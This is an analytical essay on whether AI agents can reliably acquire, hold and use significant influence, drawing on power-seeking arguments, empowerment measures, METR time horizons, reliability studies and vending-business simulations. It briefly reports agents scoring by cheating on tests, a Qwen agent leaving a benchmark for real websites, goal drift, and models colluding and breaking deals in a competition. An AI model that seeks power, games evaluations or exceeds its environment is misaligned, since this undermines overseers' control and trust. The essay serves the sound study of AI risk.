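# Whether AI agents can reliably gain and use significant influence over the world

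## What does it mean for an AI agent to acquire influence reliably?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to choose and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can't send an email, place an order or log in to anything. Software called a harness gives it tools, a memory and standing instructions. The harness runs each command the model writes, returns the result and prompts the model for the next command. This loop can continue for as long as someone pays to run it.

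*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. It lists seven capacities: representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding between them, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all of this more or less independently. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room has several of these to a small degree. Agents built on language models have much more of them, though people still choose most of their end goals. A passenger chooses a driverless car's destination and an engineer chooses a coding agent's task, while the system works out the sub-goals.

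Many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI assume that agents could gain money, access, followers or authority in the real world and use them for ends that nobody gave them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) sets out the argument in three steps. First, power helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent with almost any goal has some reason to seek it. Second, developers can't be very confident before release that training has removed this tendency. Third, a superhuman agent that valued power would be a catastrophe for humanity, in part because it would probably succeed in getting it. Recent critics have mainly attacked the first step, and Tarsney himself isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves. The third step's claim that the agent would probably succeed needs its own evidence, because an agent that sought power but was bad at getting it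 would not end up in control of much, though it could still do damage.

### Getting influence, keeping it and using it

An AI agent's influence is its capacity to make outcomes in the world depend on its aims, whether through resources, access, persuasion or authority. An agent that deletes a company's database by mistake has a large effect on the company but no influence over it, because the result didn't depend on the agent's aims.

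"Gaining and using influence" involves acquiring influence, holding it and exercising it, and being able to do one often doesn't mean being able to do the others. Someone who wins the election for chair of a residents' association has acquired influence. If she is still chair a year later, after a rival has tried to unseat her, she has held it. When she gets the landlord to mend the lift, she exercises it. Many chairs never manage that, so success at one stage is weak evidence about the others. The probabilities of success at each stage also multiply. If an agent gains an administrator's account in 90% of its attempts, keeps it past the next security review in half of those cases, and achieves its aim in half of the remainder, it completes the whole sequence less than a quarter of the time.

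It also matters whether an agent's influence was delegated or gained. A house-sitter's influence is delegated, because the owner handed over the keys and can ask for them back. A street musician who builds up a crowd of regulars has gained influence by her own efforts. Much of what agents can do today is like the house-sitter's access, since a company connects an agent to its email or payment card and can disconnect it the same afternoon. Delegated influence mostly shows what people were willing to hand over. It can still do harm, because an owner who has relied on an agent for years may find it hard to do without. Some cases are harder to classify, such as money that an agent earns by trading but that sits in an account a human opened. It then matters who can take the money back, and how hard that would be.

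Tarsney uses an example to make a point about rivalry that also bears on holding influence. A group of friends ordering pizza are so deferential that if any one of them proposed different toppings, the rest would go along. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. None of them had to win that power, and all of them would lose it as soon as one person insisted on particular toppings. An agent that gets its way among cooperative people may be in the same position, and its record so far would look identical to that of an agent that could get its way against resistance.

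### How much influence is significant

Influence comes in very different sizes, and a rough scale helps to keep them apart.

| Level | What the agent can settle | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A single transaction | One price, one refund, one reader's opinion | A complaint, a second thought |
| A standing position | A small shop's stock, an account with followers, administrator rights on a server | The owner or the platform closes the account |
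| A firm or a public institution | Budgets, hiring, contracts, rules that bind hundreds or thousands of people | Boards, auditors, courts, competitors |
| A country | Laws, taxes, the use of force | Other officials, voters, armies, other states |

An AI agent's influence is significant if it is at least on the scale of a firm or public institution, and if the agent can keep it for long enough, and against enough resistance, that the people affected can't simply reverse it the next day. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it separates influence that one annoyed person can usually undo from influence that people have to organise to undo. Actions that serve the same aim are counted together, so a million small transactions can be significant in total. Delegated influence can also be significant, as when an agent sets prices for a large retailer, but in that case the retailer acquired the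 influence, and the agent's ability to keep it against the retailer's wishes is untested.

Many risk arguments concern levels of influence above the bottom of this range. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. He contrasts a future in which some AI agents have a good chance of coming close to absolute power with a "multipolar" future, much like the present human world, in which even the most powerful individuals can't hope to. In a multipolar future, an agent could run a large company, or even a ministry, without coming close to absolute power.

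### Having an ability and happening to succeed

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies a standard philosophical account of ability to machine learning. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions (a prompt, a harness, settings for how the model picks its words) under which, across many instances of the task, the model reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

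An AI agent acquires influence reliably if it succeeds in most runs, even when conditions change. A run is one complete attempt from a fresh start. A good average isn't enough, because a few large gains can outweigh many failures. For example, an agent that loses its whole stake in nine runs out of ten and multiplies it by twenty in the tenth doubles its money on average.

On this analysis, a one-off success shows very little. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word at random. Given enough attempts, it will produce any text, including an excellent business plan, but nobody would conclude that it can plan a business. Even a long record of success can mislead. In another of their examples, a man accurately sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries, but he is only judging wear, and the forgeries in his sample happen to be in worse condition. We could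 likewise doubt the skill of an agent that made money in a market where every price rose.

Failures need to be interpreted with as much care, because a poor set-up can hide an ability. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) altered a test website so that an agent had to find the username and password for a shop's administration panel on a hidden page and then log in. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, logged in during 137 of 182 runs when the harness let it remember its previous step. Without that memory, the same model failed to log in. An evaluator who had tried only the version without memory would have concluded that the model lacked the ability, and on Harding and Sharadin's analysis would have been wrong. So a failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability only to the extent that someone has looked hard for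 conditions in which it succeeds.

The claim that a better harness would have fixed an agent's failure is a forecast until someone builds one that does, so the analysis can't be used to excuse every failure. Harding and Sharadin also separate a model's general ability from its ability in a particular deployment. A perfect content filter would remove the ability in that deployment but leave the general ability intact. For a business deciding whether to rely on an agent today, the deployed combination of model and harness is what matters. Someone worried about risk has more reason to care about the general ability, since a harness is far easier to replace than a model.

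Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test of what a language model is "trying" to do, without assuming that it has a will. An output is directed at a task when it responds to the changes that matter for the task and ignores the ones that don't. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer, 57, is correct, but the model wasn't adding. One can find this out by changing the sum to 24 plus 34, because a model directed at addition would change its answer. Rewording the question without changing the numbers should not affect that model's answer. For an agent that buys stock for a shop, one could change which supplier is cheapest and see whether the orders change, then swap the suppliers' names and see whether the orders stay the same.

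The test has limits, most of which Harding and Sharadin concede. For some tasks, every change to the input is relevant, so there is nothing to hold constant. Researchers can also never fully determine the best explanation from behaviour alone, and may have to look at the model's internal computations. The test is probably harder to apply to long tasks, because a run of several thousand steps rarely produces the same result twice, so there is no single output to compare before and after a change.

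The notion is useful when models refuse. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries and has little effect on how well it does when it tries. An agent's refusal to deceive a customer is therefore no evidence of whether it could. If a model tries only a few times, its success rate on those attempts is weak evidence too.

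Requiring success in most attempts is sensible if the question is whether someone could depend on the agent. For harmful abilities, a much lower rate might be enough to worry about, and Harding and Sharadin allow the threshold to vary with the capability. An agent that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred. This assumes that failures use up no resources and alert nobody, which is often false when an agent is trying to gain influence. For example, a bank that catches one fraud looks harder for the next. A low success rate is therefore more worrying when an agent can fail without being noticed.

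### Measuring potential influence

There is also a formal measure of influence, called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It makes no reference to any goal. For an agent in situation $s$,

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

where $A$ is a sequence of actions, $S'$ is the state of the world afterwards, and $p(a)$ is the set of probabilities with which the agent picks among the possible sequences. $I$ is mutual information: the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces one's uncertainty about the later state. It equals $H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$, the uncertainty about the later state minus whatever uncertainty remains once one knows the actions. The maximum is there because the measure concerns what the agent could do with the best possible spread of actions, whatever it in fact does.

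In a deterministic world each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state, so knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty and the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in *Empowerment*. For example, an agent in a building might go left or right three times, with each of the eight possible routes leading to a different room. If it picks among the routes with equal probability, each room has probability 1/8, and the uncertainty is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, one for each choice. If chance decides the last turn instead, knowing the agent's choices still leaves two possible rooms, which is one bit of uncertainty, and empowerment falls to 2 bits. If all eight routes led to the same room, empowerment would be zero. Jung, Polani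 and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give a small example with three states and two actions. Empowerment over a single step is zero where both actions have the same outcome, one bit where their outcomes always differ, and something in between where the outcomes overlap.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the control available to an agent, from effective empowerment, the control its actual behaviour achieves. An agent with 3 bits of potential empowerment makes no use of them if it always walks to the same room. Similarly, a hiker on a peak who could take any of several trails down has potential empowerment, and a hiker who picks a trail and descends it has effective empowerment. The distinction roughly tracks the one between holding influence and exercising it. In one of the paper's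 simulations, an agent in a grid needs a key to enter some of the rooms. A program that maximises potential empowerment picks up the key first and then goes to the middle of the grid, which looks a lot like acquiring access before having a use for it.

Ji and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a well-placed agent is also an effective one. If the world has a finite number of states and the agent's rewards are drawn at random, with no state favoured over another, then the reward it can expect from its best available behaviour is at least a fixed fraction of its empowerment. They also show that this guarantee fails when only certain states matter, because an agent can then have arbitrarily high empowerment and almost no ability to get what is rewarded.

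If one of the eight rooms contains a safe and a guard locks that room, the agent can still reach the other seven. Its empowerment drops from 3 bits to $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81. By this measure it has lost only 6% of its influence, even if its sole aim was to reach the safe, which it can no longer do.

Empowerment is also hard to calculate when the guard adapts. The calculation requires a fixed account of how the world responds to each action. That account can include a guard with fixed habits, but it is much harder to include one who watches the agent, learns its routes and changes the locks overnight, and people who resist an agent are likely to adapt in this way. Song and colleagues note a related omission: empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide. This is a weakness in a measure of influence, because much human power takes this form.

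Song and colleagues have nevertheless tried the measure on language-model agents, by estimating effective empowerment from the text of their interactions. On a web-browsing benchmark, with four models, the estimate correlated closely with task performance in three kinds of task (0.83 to 0.94). It did not correlate with performance in a fourth, online shopping, perhaps because the agents could already reach the pages they needed and the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. When Song and colleagues pooled the benchmark's results, the correlation was only 0.39. A Qwen model did badly on tasks set in a copy of Reddit but still scored high on empowerment, because in 40% of its runs it left the test for real websites, where it reached many different states that didn't help with the task.

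The measure did better in the login experiment. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.27 bits, and typing invalid ones scored about −0.09 (the negative value comes from the approximation, since true mutual information can't be negative). The estimator was given no information that logging in was important. So empowerment may be useful for detecting when an agent's reach suddenly grows, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent can do anything in particular with that reach.

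### Why power has no single scale

Tarsney gives a reason to doubt that a better formula would fix this. He treats power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, and describes each position an agent could be in by the set of lotteries available there, where a lottery is an assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, it confers more power. An agent that gains money or computing power may come close to this, since such resources help with nearly everything. But most real choices make some lotteries available and rule out others, and this comparison can't rank the positions that result.

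His proof that the gap can't be filled uses two positions, which can be illustrated with four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent has a veto. It can rule out any one outcome, and the other three each get probability 1/3. In the second, it has a push, which raises any one outcome to probability 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with three perfect outcomes (worth 1) and one terrible one (worth 0), can use the veto to remove the terrible outcome and be sure of 1, while the push gives it an expected value of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with one perfect outcome and three worthless ones, can expect 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the push. The two agents therefore correctly rank the positions in opposite orders, so any complete ranking of positions by power will sometimes fail to predict which one an agent with unknown goals would more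 likely choose.

Empowerment does give a complete ranking, but in this case the ranking is wrong. The veto comes to about 0.42 bits and the push to about 0.21, so by that measure the veto confers twice the influence, even though the hard-to-please agent would be worse off with it.

Tarsney's result assumes agents that maximise expected utility, and it concerns what such agents would choose when nothing is known about their goals. It bears indirectly, but fairly strongly, on what agents are able to do. The problem mostly disappears for an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, because that agent is well placed whatever its goals are. For a less powerful agent, such as one with a shop, an audience or a set of passwords, the question of how much influence it has often has no answer until someone specifies what it is supposed to bring about.

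## How long can agents work before they fail?

Building a business, a following or a position in an institution usually takes months and requires getting many things right. An agent that can only do the first hour of such work won't gain much influence. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the length of tasks agents can complete without help. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do.

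### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time:

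$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of $t$ at which the same curve crosses 80%. METR's reviewers also look for runs where the agent scored by cheating, which can change the result.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people start with no background knowledge of the task, like a new hire, so someone who already knew the project would need less time.

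GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of under four minutes. In January 2026 METR (2026) put GPT-5 at about three and a half hours and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Since the start of 2024 the doubling time has been 89 days on METR's newer set of tasks and 109 days on its older set, so the choice of tasks accounts for some of the apparent acceleration.

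METR warns that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with these tasks. Estimating an agent's time horizon requires tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it passes, and the best agents now pass most of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed humans on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at 12 hours, the confidence interval runs from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). So the true horizon of Mythos Preview might be 20 hours or several times that.

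Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis treating these times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better supported than any single horizon, although ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the trend too.

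It's less clear what the tasks can show about influence. METR's original paper lists several ways they differ from real work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* bases part of its criticism on that list. A program scores every task. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. This seems too strong, since a rise from minutes to most of a day on unfamiliar software problems is a real gain in ability. But an agent trying to gain influence would face rivals, limited funds and serious consequences for mistakes all at once, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

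METR has since tried to extend what its tests can measure. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days, mainly to judge how far the model might speed up AI research (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evidence. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI models, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A months-long attempt to gain influence would involve a lot of this kind of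 judgement, such as deciding which people to approach or when to give up on a plan.

### A constant chance of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation for METR's results, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task (again counted in human working time), however far it has got. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

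$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. It works like radioactive decay: each additional $h$ of work halves the chance of success. To find the length an agent can manage at some success rate $p$, one rearranges this to $t = h \log_2(1/p)$. With a horizon of 16 hours, that gives about 5.2 hours at 80% and only 14 minutes at 99%.

Ord suggests that agents fail more often on longer tasks because a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps. If it noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate per step would rise to 99.9%, and its chance of completing all hundred would rise to 90%. A modest improvement in checking its own work could therefore let an agent do much longer tasks. Ord also observed that the success of METR's human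 testers fell more slowly with task length than a constant success rate per step would predict, perhaps because people are better at going back to fix their mistakes. But some mistakes can't be fixed, such as sending an email that angers a supplier.

The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours for Mythos Preview, well above METR's figure of 3 hours 6 minutes. (Naam, discussed below, gives four hours, also below the prediction.) The true gap may be bigger, because the prediction is based on a 50% horizon of 16 hours, which is a lower bound. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was also shorter than predicted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first values for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, while Ord's formula predicts about 93 minutes at 80%. METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting,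 so the exact size of either gap isn't very reliable.

Both gaps nevertheless point to a flatter curve than Ord's, with more failures on short tasks and fewer on very long ones. The table below shows how much this could matter. It treats the 16 hours as exact and uses the type of curve METR uses, drawn through METR's two values for Mythos Preview.

| Time a human needs | Success if the chance of failure is constant | Success on a curve through METR's two values |
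|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 87% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 18% | 32% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 0.1% | 13% |

On the flatter curve, the agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about four minutes. But it would finish a month's work about one time in eight, compared with one time in a thousand if its chance of failure were constant. The last two rows deserve little weight because they extend the curves far beyond the range where METR trusts its data.

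The curve is probably flatter because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. Difficulty for an AI also doesn't rise steadily with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty increases linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the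 same reason, agents with 99% horizons of 4 and 14 minutes might have almost the same ability.

Whether an agent can finish a project lasting months depends partly on why it fails. It can often overcome bad luck by trying again, but more attempts won't help with a kind of problem it can't solve. A long project is more likely than a short one to contain such a problem, so an agent might do nine tenths of the work very well and still never finish without help.

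A project that lasts months can consist of many short tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system does count as one long task, because each repair reveals new problems that only make sense in light of the earlier ones. Answering a shop's customers for a year is more like the maths problems, and building a political coalition is probably more like the debugging. An agent with a short time horizon may therefore still be able to carry out some long projects, but the ambitious routes to influence are mostly single long tasks.

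### Keeping a position from month to month

The same arithmetic applies to holding influence. Suppose an agent has a position, such as control of an account, and a 95% chance of keeping it through each month. Its chance of still having it after two years is $0.95^{24}$, or 29%. For a 90% chance of keeping it that long, the agent would need a 99.6% chance each month. Six months without trouble would be very little evidence that its position was that secure.

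These figures apply only if every month is equally dangerous and every position equally safe. If half of the positions had a monthly survival rate of 99% and the other half 91%, the average in the first month would still be 95%, but about 44% of the agents would remain after two years, most of them in the safer positions. Opposition could instead lower survival rates over time, because a position becomes more worth attacking as it grows and rivals learn from failed attempts to remove an agent. No one has measured these rates for agents in the real world, and researchers' year-long business simulations mostly lack such rivals.

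### Getting the same result twice

A long horizon measured at a 50% success rate is little evidence that an agent is dependable. Marcus makes this objection to the alarm over Mythos Preview in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that 50% is a low bar and that a graph based on it doesn't address reliable performance. In response to calls for a 99% horizon, METR says that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since those at 50% and 80% have done so. METR may well be right about the rate of growth, but the 99% horizon would still be very short. If an agent's 99% horizon is a few minutes now, it could double several times and still be shorter than a working day.

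Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied the problem more directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and ran each task five times. GAIA consists of questions that require tools such as web search, and τ-bench simulates customer service. One of their measures was outcome consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task under the same conditions. An agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent, so the measure is separate from accuracy.

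Two agents can have the same accuracy but differ in consistency. For example, two imaginary agents might each succeed in 60% of runs across ten tasks. The first always completes the same six tasks and fails the other four, while the second has a 60% chance of completing any task on each run. The first is perfectly consistent, and the second is about as inconsistent as an agent can be. A user could learn which six tasks to give the first agent, but couldn't rely on the second for any task, because its chance of succeeding five times in a row is only 8%.

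Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had risen much less than accuracy across successive models. The study used only two benchmarks, a small sample of what agents do, and its five runs per task give only a rough picture of each one. A different harness might also have produced different scores. The finding concerns the pace of improvement, so it doesn't imply that agents can't become reliable, but it does suggest that one can't infer reliability from a rising accuracy score. An inconsistent agent is hard to plan around in a project lasting months, because even the steps it has already done successfully may fail next time.

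### Success on real work

OpenAI has published figures on how coding agents perform in its own researchers' work, which is less artificial than a benchmark. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. Success rates depended heavily on the type of work: 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

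These figures also suggest that the chance of failure isn't constant. Tasks in the second group are about twice as long as those in the first, so under Ord's formula the second group's success rate should be the square of the first group's. That would be 5% in March and 21% in October, but OpenAI's figures were 13% and 35%. The agents' success rate apparently fell less with length than the formula predicts, which again fits a mixture of tasks they can do and tasks they can't.

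The improvement over time calls for caution, partly because OpenAI made the estimates about its own products. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if researchers began handing over harder work, and overstate it if they learned which work suited agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also notes that completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

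Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The OpenAI estimate makes some allowance for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolating METR's 80% horizons to the newest models gives values 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

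Part of that gap arises because METR's human testers lack the background knowledge of a company's own experts. By one estimate, this could make METR's task lengths up to ten times as long as an expert would need. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained, and messier work is a plausible reason for the rest. Naam's comparison is persuasive evidence of how capable agents are, but weaker evidence of how fast they are improving, since OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months.

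OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful despite these failure rates. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. They can tolerate an agent that fails more than half the time on a morning's work because they choose its tasks, check the results and discard the bad ones. They also do most of the planning themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning in OpenAI's earlier data, from January to August. An agent seeking influence for itself would have nobody to plan and check its work, although it could perhaps run several copies of itself and have some check the others.

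Outside software, agents started from a much lower level. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken its freelancer about 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Many failures involved corrupted files, missing parts or poor-quality work.

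Every agent in that first round is older than Claude Opus 4.5, so 2.5% is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The result is more informative when compared with the time horizons of that period. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours, so Ord's formula would give it an 11% chance of completing a software task as long as the median project. No agent came close to that rate, which suggests that length was only part of the difficulty and that horizons measured on software tasks don't apply to work that has to satisfy a client.

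### Drifting goals and incoherent failures

An agent on a long project could also keep working competently but lose track of its goal. In a 2025 report on goal drift, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested this by having agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. They gave each agent an explicit goal, then exposed it to pressure from competing goals. The best performer, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some degree, and they drifted more as the record of their past actions grew and they became more likely to repeat patterns in it.

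Later models have drifted less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Achyutha Menon and colleagues repeated the trading test in 2026 with newer models, most of which kept to their goals even under deliberate pressure. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued in the same direction. This could be a serious problem for a project lasting months. No model can take in several months of work at once, so the agent has to rely on notes and logs, and its owner may replace the underlying model part-way through. A small departure from the goal early on could then persist because each successor treats the record as a guide to what it should be doing. The evidence so far comes from fairly short runs in two simulated environments, the trading test and an emergency room where the agent triages patients. A better system of notes might prevent most of this inherited drift.

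*The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, concerns the form that failures take. An agent might fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome, or by doing something different and senseless each time. To separate these, the researchers repeated each task many times and split the model's error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts:

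$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Incoherence is near 0 when a model makes the same error every time, and near 1 when its errors vary with no consistent direction. Across the tasks and models in the study, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger and more capable models were more incoherent.

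If this holds over months, an agent that fails at a long project will more often waste its efforts than steadily build influence for some unintended purpose, though it could still do damage. Hägele and colleagues found that combining many attempts at the same problem reduces incoherence, because random errors cancel out. This works for calculations, but most actions in the world, such as making an offer to an investor, can't be repeated many times and averaged.

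But incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. If a model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, its incoherence is 20%. If a later model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, its incoherence is 50%, but total error has fallen from 10 to 2. The later model would be far more likely to complete a long project, even though a larger share of its remaining failures would be incoherent.

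## What happens when agents are given money and a business to run?

Running a business is a closer test of whether an agent could build up resources in the world than most of METR's software tasks, because a business has rivals, customers and a budget that can run out. Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded it in 2023. Andon has put agents in charge of both simulated and real businesses, and the results have been very different between the two.

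### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well language models run a simulated vending machine. Individual tasks, such as emailing a supplier or setting a price, are easy. Doing them sensibly for a long time is harder, and the agents' performance often deteriorated as the runs went on. Backlund and Petersson also point out that the job involves acquiring capital and managing resources, abilities that someone could misuse.

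Andon's second version, Vending-Bench 2, starts the agent with $500 and runs for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the new version added suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

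Scores have risen, though not steadily. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, finished with an average of just over $8,000, ahead of the OpenAI and Google models that Futurism compared it with. In May, Opus 4.8 did much worse than the Opus and Sonnet models before it, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 5 then set a record of $11,182 in July.

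Andon estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, so the record is about 18% of that. A person actually playing the game might earn far less. In the original version, the human baseline was only $844, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, and several models beat it easily. The two versions differ too much to compare dollar amounts directly, but whether agents are better than humans at this game depends on which human baseline is used.

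The final balance, averaged over five runs, also doesn't show how often the agent did badly. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, points out that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded. One agent might reach its balance because it happened to find a cheap supplier in the first week, and another because it priced carefully all year. Probably only the second would do well with different suppliers.

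### Agents competing with each other

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. The competitors in the July 2026 round were Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each was told to make more money than the others. They knew their rivals were AI agents, but not which model ran which machine, because the agents went by human pseudonyms.

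Press reports disagree about which model won a simulated vending competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, at $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also presents that figure as the result of competitive play, but then reports that Sol won. TechFeed reports that $11,182 was Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone. It says that in the Arena, where models compete, Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechFeed is probably right, since its version explains how Opus 5 could have the highest average balance and still lose to Sol. If so, Opus 5 ended up with over a third less money when it had rivals, although the two tests may differ in other ways.

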